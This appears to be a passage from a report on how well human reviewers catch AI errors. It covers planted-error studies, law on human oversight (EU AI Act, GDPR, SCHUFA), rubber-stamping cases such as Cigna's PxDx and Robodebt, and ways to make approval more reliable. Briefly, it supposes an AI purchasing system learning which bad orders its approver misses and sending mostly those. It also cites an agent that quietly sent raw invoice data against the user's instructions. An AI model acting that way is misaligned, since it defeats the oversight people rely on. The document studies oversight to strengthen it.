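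When researchers plant errors in experiments, they often make the AI fail much more frequently than it would in normal use. A large Swedish trial tested what happens to patients when the AI works as usual. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

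Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both figures count a cancer as missed if it was found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

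AI screening probably benefits patients less than the extra detections suggest. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. But cancers that surfaced between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, and that drop could be due to chance. So most of the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 would not have surfaced within two years if screening had missed them. Earlier treatment may still help these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

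This result seems to conflict with an experiment in which radiologists did badly with AI. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work appears in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using suggestions they believed came from AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

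Both results can be true, because a low catch rate does little damage when errors are rare. When 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of scans right. If they had behaved the same way when only 2% were wrong, they would have got about 79% right. The Swedish trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and software, which included the software flagging cancers that people would have overlooked. It did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software.

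It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another breast-screening trial in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as standard reading (margin of error 93% to 104%).

### Do people and AI do better together?

The largest collection of evidence on this question is in *AutoAnalysis*, where Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

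People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so a typical person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

A small part of that shortfall comes from the method. Picking the higher of two averages after seeing the results tends to select one that chance has raised. With fifty participants in each group, this would raise the standard by less than 0.1, so it can't account for most of the 0.35.

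An earlier analysis by the same three researchers found a similar pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down that analysis's results by whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better alone, adding AI improved their performance by 0.46, but when the AI did better alone, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54.

A person can make a good AI system worse by overruling it when it is right. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *s* the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only when

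*bc* > (1 − *b*)*s*.

Suppose the manager catches 40% of bad orders. If 10% of orders are bad, she corrects 4 in every 100, so she can wrongly refuse at most 4 of the 90 good ones, or 4.4%, without making more errors than she corrects. If only 1% are bad, that limit falls to 0.4% of the good ones. The same manager can therefore reduce errors when 10% of orders are bad but add to them when 1% are.

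In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action refused 60% of overreaching actions and 6% of necessary ones. By this formula, their review would help whenever more than 9% of actions were bad. In the experiment 39% were, so it clearly helped. The 9% assumes that approving a bad action costs as much as refusing a necessary one, which is rarely true in practice. If a bad order costs the pump maker fifty times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

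People working with AI can give its predictions too little weight overall and still accept its most confident answers with too little checking. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's as independent, although both partly reflect the same scan. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people again responded too little to AI predictions, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

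The averages from these analyses apply only loosely to approving orders. Vaccaro and colleagues included writing and other creative work, and found that results varied widely between experiments. They had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. They found that explanations and a division of labour were associated with better results, but this doesn't establish that either one causes the improvement.

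Most laboratory experiments also give people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 studies in the earlier analysis and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they were right. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. The average may therefore underestimate how well a purchasing manager with years of experience with her suppliers catches errors, if she learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

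### Why catch rates differ so widely

The experiments with planted errors produced catch rates from about one in seven to three in five:

| Experiment | What reviewers had to catch | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 14% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | A wrong suggestion about a scan | 12 of 40 | 20% |
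| Skitka | An instruction that the gauges contradicted | 6 of 100 | 35% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in code | 2 of 6 | 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | A wrong suggestion about a scan | 12 of 40 | 46% |
| Yan, people who decided on everything | An action nobody had requested | 7 of 18 | 60% |

Differences between the tasks explain much of this. Yan's participants read that the assistant wanted to post publicly about their trip, and they could decide immediately whether they wanted that. Anthropic's testers saw a technical command in the middle of other work and had to figure out what it would do. The programmers had to think of a test that nobody had suggested. Even within that experiment, the programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

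Error frequency probably matters too. The lowest catch rate in the table comes from the study with one planted error per session, and the highest from the study in which 39% of actions were bad. The tasks also differed, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to error frequency. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* varied the frequency of mismatches within a single task, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Making mismatches rarer biased people's answers, and people with AI did no better overall than the AI alone. Most real purchasing systems presumably produce bad orders less often than these experiments did, so a manager could well catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a short test.

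Expertise helps, but not enough to make sign-offs reliable. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects in code, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones but still missed over half. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

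A company's keenest AI users may not be its best reviewers. Programmers who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. The Greek teachers who were most comfortable with technology seemed especially inclined to leave a harsh AI mark unchanged, though the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

The effect of stakes is the hardest to judge, because participants in most of these experiments had nothing to lose. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more carefully. Yan's participants refused a public post much more often than a phone call, which suggests that people pay attention to consequences they can picture. But high stakes don't guarantee a high catch rate. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists who believed they were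 reading real patients' scans still missed 30% of the planted cancers, even with no AI involved.

Some published error rates look much lower only because they include cases in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the report on the 28 pathology experts, puts automation bias at about 7%, because wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate in 38 of all 560 assessments. If the AI had been wrong in 100 of them, experts would have given up a correct estimate in at least 38% of the cases where that could happen. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that AI misled quiz teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first, but the AI was also right in many of those cases. In both experiments, people had formed their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the pump maker's manager starts from a finished order.

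Researchers also don't try to choose planted errors that will get past the reviewer. But a purchasing system with divergent goals might learn from past approvals which bad orders the manager tends to miss, and then send her mostly those. For the programmers, that would mean a catch rate near 8%, as on their hardest task, instead of the 39% average.

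## What do laws ask of human approvers, and what happens in practice?

Laws that require human involvement in automated decisions mostly protect individuals who want a loan, a job or a benefit. Few apply to business purchases, such as an order for pump housings. They are still useful for judging how reliable sign-offs are outside the laboratory, because courts, inquiries and journalists have examined what approvers did when decisions numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

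### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The list in *Annex III* includes systems that filter job applications, score people's creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or price life and health insurance, but not systems that handle ordinary company purchasing. If the pump maker bought one AI system to choose suppliers and another to screen applicants for its factory, only the second would normally be high-risk.

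In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's provider, usually its developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

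Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to step in and stop the system, but it doesn't generally require a sign-off. The exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the EU or a member state can waive this for police and border authorities if it considers the check disproportionate.

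These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hiring system lawfully on sale before 2 December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly.

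It is also unclear how anyone will test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a hiring system has a stop button and that its manual mentions automation bias. An experimenter might plant fifty wrongly rejected applicants among a recruiter's cases and count how many of the errors she catches. A system could pass the checklist even if she caught only seven, because Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate.

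### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, goes further for some decisions. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

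The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

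The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

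In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority. Suppose a loan officer signs every refusal but lends to only 1% of applicants with low scores. Despite her signature, the score still largely determines the outcome. If she studies payslips and lends to 40% of those applicants, the score is much less decisive. But the judgment sets no threshold, and a high rate of agreement with the score is as ambiguous as a high approval rate.

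The judgment also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how far its reasoning extends to a recommendation that stays inside one company, where the gap in explanations is smaller. The GDPR protects individuals, so a supplier that is a limited company couldn't use Article 22 to challenge its rejection by the pump maker's software, though a self-employed machinist might.

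Article 22 may still change. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed revising it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft by the EU's member governments appeared to drop that revision, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had agreed on a position and would now negotiate the final text.

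### Directors have to be human

Like Delaware, Germany and Britain require companies to have human directors. All members of a German public company's management board must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. The announcement attracted publicity, but VITAL did not legally become a director.

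Such rules give people formal authority but don't ensure that they examine what they approve. Courts have sometimes held approvers responsible for failing to do so. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the company's sale for about $690 million, even though the price was well above the market value of the shares. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute presentation, without reading the merger agreement.

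Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies shield their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and many companies did so. A director who approved an AI system's merger plan without reading it would therefore often risk little of her own money, unless she acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is uncertain whether an AI system's report would qualify on its own, but an employee could submit it under their own name.

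### A warning without time to read

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the Act's word for the operator. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. For example, a hiring system may display a warning against relying on it too much, but a recruiter whose employer sends them 400 applications a day has little more than a minute for each one.

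Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts should read it together with Article 14, so that deployers share providers' duty to address the bias. They also argue that Article 14 demands measures that actually reduce the bias, because it says oversight must be effective. This reading is reasonable, but providers may still treat adding a notice as enough.

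A system's design can also cause automation bias, but the Act doesn't treat this as a reason to classify the system as high-risk. Providers can exempt some systems with listed uses from this classification if they themselves judge the risk to be small, for instance because the system only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on such systems too.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the law were better worded. One bad approval can't prove automation bias, since people make mistakes on their own. Experts would need records of many decisions, including time stamps that might reveal inattention. They would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and people can disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails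 if its provider has set 80% as the minimum, though one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. An employer could still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

In a 2025 paper, the EDPS, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, described twelve common assumptions about human oversight as flawed. Several concern reviewers, who are assumed to know when to intervene, have the authority to do so and be in a fit state to take over at short notice. Others concern the software, such as the assumption that it will hand unusual cases to a person. The EDPS also rejects the idea that reviewers can make up for a bad system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the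 time or knowledge to challenge the system.

The last assumption is that reviewers want the right things. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with advice from an AI system that either had or had not been designed to limit discrimination. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. This failure differs from automation bias, because a reviewer who thinks independently of the software can still approve an unfair decision that suits her employer.

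The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. A stop button meets only the first, a means of intervening, and reviewers also need enough information to judge the decision, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit their role.

### Can a safeguard make things worse?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency criticized for using an unreliable tool can answer that an official has the final say, and can later blame that official for the tool's errors. Green would instead require the agency to prove, before it uses a tool, that the tool is suitable and that people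 can oversee it as proposed.

His argument depends on what the agency would have done without the promise of oversight. For example, officials working alone might wrongly reject 1,000 benefit claims a year. A new tool might wrongly reject 5,000, of which reviewers would catch 40%, leaving 3,000. If the agency would have adopted the tool anyway, the reviewers prevent 2,000 wrongful rejections. If it could adopt the tool only because reviewers made it look safe, the oversight rule adds 2,000.

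There is also a good case for requiring human involvement, because reviewers do stop some serious errors. In a UK government test in July 2026, for example, a human reviewer stopped a harmful software contribution by an AI agent. Even a review that catches few errors is worthwhile if it costs little and doesn't become an excuse for buying a worse system.

The right to contest a decision also improves on routine approval by giving the reviewer new evidence and a specific reason to look, which most reviewers in experiments lacked. A loan officer who checks a score usually has the same information the software used. An applicant who challenges a refusal can tell the officer that an unpaid bill on the record belonged to someone with the same name. However, the right protects only people who learn of the decision and have the energy to challenge it.

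Human review also slows an organisation down, which limits how many people it can harm in a day. A legal duty to examine each case gives courts grounds to act when nobody has done so, as American courts did in response to "robo-signing".

### Foreclosure papers at one a minute

In many American states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must go to court. It usually submits an affidavit in which an employee swears to know the facts about the debt. After the housing market collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders needed a great many of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a signing team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month, which would allow about one minute for each if he worked 21 eight-hour days.

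In a 2010 deposition for a case in Maine, Stephan said he checked the figures in an affidavit but did not read the rest or inspect the attached documents. He also did not sign in front of a notary, although the papers stated that he had. The trial court withdrew the judgment it had given the lender. Maine's highest court upheld that decision in 2011 and called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice".

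The approvers' situation resembled the purchasing manager's, although no AI was involved. A signer who stopped to read the loan file would have delayed the queue, while the homeowner bore most of the harm from a mistake. Federal regulators reviewed 14 mortgage companies in 2011 and found that they had too few staff and inadequate training. In 2012 the five largest agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over their handling of mortgages and foreclosures.

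The regulators also checked about 2,800 foreclosure files. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, so most of the unread affidavits probably supported a real debt. But some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was protected by military service or bankruptcy, or was keeping to a new payment plan. A careful signer might have stopped these. The true number of such cases could be higher than the files suggest, since the mortgage companies had compiled the files themselves.

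### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the test a patient had received with the diagnosis on the claim. If the two didn't match Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the program sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures come from internal records that Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

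That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials at once. Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these times are much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a high approval rate, which could also result from an accurate program.

Cigna saved money on each claim it denied, and patients could be left with the bill. An internal document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so appeals would correct few errors. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for mostly inexpensive tests, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that patients had already received the care. This fairly answers the charge that software had withheld treatment, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could have reviewed the claims. Nobody has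 published the share of denials that were wrong, so the share of errors the doctors caught is unknown.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal judge let part of the case continue in 2025. A law California passed in 2024 requires a licensed professional, not an AI system, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Doctors were already signing Cigna's denials, so such a law will help little unless regulators also check how the doctors decide.

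### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles by their age, education, work history and answers in an interview. Poland had about 1.8 million registered unemployed people at the end of 2014. The profile determined what help someone could get, and people in the third profile got very little. An adviser could change the profile, but a 2015 report by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, *Profiling the unemployed in Poland*, found that advisers did so in only 0.58% of cases.

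The rate alone doesn't show whether the profiles were accurate. Advisers could also get a different profile without recording a change, by helping a client rephrase an answer. But according to the EDPS, advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the program. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers in those offices could get into trouble for using their formal power to decide.

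Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because the government had specified the data it collected in a ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament. Poland abandoned profiling in 2019. The tribunal's objection did not depend on how often advisers changed profiles, so the case ended without a ruling on whether their oversight was real.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and removed much of the human review. The welfare agency had long compared people's reported income with their tax records. Officers investigated differences and could ask employers for payslips, which limited them to roughly 20,000 cases a year. From 2016, an automated system sent up to 20,000 notices a week. The agency asked recipients to explain differences that were often years old. If they didn't, the system could spread their yearly income evenly across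 the year.

That assumption is badly wrong for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread her total earnings of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights. She would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income, and the system would calculate a debt she didn't owe.

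Accounts differ on how much human review was left. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that automation had replaced officers' checks. The EDPS writes that employees were formally responsible for validating debt notices but processed many without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Timing may explain part of the difference, because in an early phase, before the online system took over, staff calculated debts from averages by hand. Careful review would not have helped much in that phase, because staff were instructed to use the averages and would have needed permission to question that rule.

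Some reviewers outside the agency did question the method. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal or change the scheme, so his rulings corrected individual debts while the system kept producing new ones. Government lawyers had already raised doubts about the method in 2014, but the government was counting on more than A$1 billion in savings.

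The government conceded in a 2019 test case that a debt based on averages was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had used the scheme to claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a legal basis. The government repaid what it had collected, agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation and, in 2025, offered another A$475 million.

### Judges who disagree with the score

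American judges are much freer to overrule software than Cigna's doctors or Poland's advisers were, and they do overrule it. Since 2011 Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and has encouraged release without bail for people with low or moderate scores. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

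Overriding a risk score doesn't necessarily improve the decision. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. If that is right, the judges' discretion made outcomes less equal.

It is hard to tell whether judges are more accurate than the algorithm when they overrule it, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a method for this problem that uses differences in how often judges release similar defendants. It finds that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these judges' departures were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the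 algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to recent dramatic events.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, was more favourable to human judgement. It analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score. Seeing the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The value of departing from a score therefore depends on the tool and the judge, and a court can't assume either is better without testing both.

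Judges also care about things other than accuracy. Virginia gave its judges a risk score to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending. Judges often departed from the score to be lenient to young people, whom it rated as high-risk partly because of their age. Many of those departures may have been mistakes if the only goal was to predict crime. But the score did not measure blame, and a judge may reasonably think that a nineteen-year-old deserves less of it than a forty-year-old for the same offence.

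## What makes human approval more reliable?

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each denial, and managers forbade some Polish advisers to change a profile. Employers and software makers choose such conditions and can change them. They can send reviewers fewer requests, show them better evidence, add a second opinion or test them with planted errors. Experiments support some of these remedies, though most of the experiments are small and nearly every remedy takes time or money.

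### Asking less often

A manager who receives fewer requests can spend longer on each. If the company asks her only about orders that are expensive or hard to cancel, each check also protects more money, but nobody looks at the other orders. Suppose she catches 14% of bad orders when she has to approve everything and 60% when she sees only the large ones. These are roughly the lowest and highest catch rates in the experiments with planted errors. At those rates, asking only about large orders prevents more losses than asking about every order if the large ones account for more than 23% (14/60) of the money that bad orders would lose.

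People also switch off approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do (a few involved both). Of the 16 people in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only 3 read requests carefully.

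*Options, Not Clicks* proposes narrower standing permissions. The manager could let the system reorder gaskets from one supplier for up to $2,000 without also allowing other purchases. Such rules save effort only if they settle some decisions in advance, but most of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment were just instructions for the assistant to ask.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone and require extra confirmation if it can't. For example, an order the supplier will cancel for free needs less attention than one for custom castings. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, so a long run of approvals is a poor reason to let an agent act without asking.

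An agent that asks for approval less often can also ask too late to prevent wasted work. If it makes a mistake at step 3 of a job with 30 one-minute steps, a check at the end comes after 27 minutes of wasted work, while a check after step 10 comes after seven. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. Among 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, checks placed this way cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The experiment measured time, so it doesn't show whether people caught more errors.

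### Levels of confirmation on agent platforms

Several companies already sort an agent's actions by how much human involvement they need. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator had three levels. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service has two levels, in which the user either confirms an action or takes back control to change its details or add information. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers set which actions need review and lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each one.

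The option to edit an order makes it easier to disagree with it. A manager who wants 80 housings instead of 100 might approve the order if her only alternative were to reject it and start again.

Many developers also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the agent's record measures results. But if a manager approved last year's orders without checking them, a year without refusals is no evidence that the orders were good. The levels of approval also don't show how many bad actions people catch at each one.

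### Approving plans

Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show whether they reject the right plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on an older model, GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks such as making payments and planning a trip. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could step in while the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

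Three of the six plans were flawed. The worst combined two actions in one step, so the assistant missed a payment. Editing raised this plan's quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and increased the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people's edits lowered the quality of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and on average editing made plans slightly worse. It also increased mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

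Most participants trusted the flawed plans. Their trust matched the quality of a flawed plan in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. Even with a perfect plan, the assistant in one task often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people couldn't step in at this stage, at most 6% of the results were right, compared with 22% or 23% when they could.

Newer models presumably write better plans, so reviewers have fewer flaws to fix and are more likely to make a good plan worse. The manager can still use a plan to set a budget or rule out a supplier, but she would also need to see the resulting orders, or at least a sample of them.

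### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who work out their own answer before seeing the system's have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. In their experiment with 199 people, these functions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, and participants who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a similar benefit from answering first.

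Bad advice can still sway people who answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI system's estimates. On average, they then moved about halfway towards them, whether this made their own estimates better or worse.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, evidence and confidence before they see any AI output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on AI or make accountants cling to wrong first answers.

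Fully independent judgement would require the manager to choose a supplier for every order herself, which would cancel most of what the pump maker saves by automating. As a less demanding check, she could write down the price she expects and the steel grade she needs before she sees the system's draft. This would reveal an inflated quote or the wrong material, but not whether the system had left out a better supplier.

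### Evidence from outside the system

A purchasing system that writes its own justification controls much of what the manager knows about the order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

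Hossain and colleagues proposed a separate program that records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own account. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What reviewers saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
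| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers caught 45% of bad requests with the first display and 76% with the last, while the rate of wrongful refusals rose by about 6 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the last display is better than the first whenever more than 16% of requests are bad. If approving a bad request does fifty times as much harm as refusing a good one, that threshold falls to 0.4%. Neither threshold accounts for the reviewer's time.

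Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be chance, since only 20 people used each display. That gain also disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether or not the display stated the combined effect.

The volunteers saw accurate statements, but in a separate test the recording program missed 13 of 120 violations, and it did worse when its records were incomplete. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, which they have not yet tested. The pump maker could get some of the benefit more simply by showing the manager the supplier's original quote and a credit agency's report beside the system's two-line justification.

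### Limits on caseload

Time pressure makes the other remedies hard to use, because a reviewer with thirty seconds per order can't read a credit report. The evidence for any particular limit on reviewers' workload is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and the pathology experts moved further towards the AI's estimates under time pressure, but neither experiment tested a limit.

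The staffing needed is easier to estimate. Checking 960 orders a day for five minutes each takes 80 hours, or ten full-time reviewers. A company that sets such a limit without hiring them has to let the remaining orders either wait or go out unchecked. If it doesn't choose which, the manager will probably go back to approving orders without checking them.

### Two reviewers

Two reviewers who each catch 40% of bad orders would together catch 64% if their misses were unrelated. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If each reviewer catches 70% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, each still averages 40%, but together they catch only 55%. If either can stop an order, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, together they also stop nearly 10% of good orders. The gain shrinks further if each reviewer takes less care because someone else is checking.

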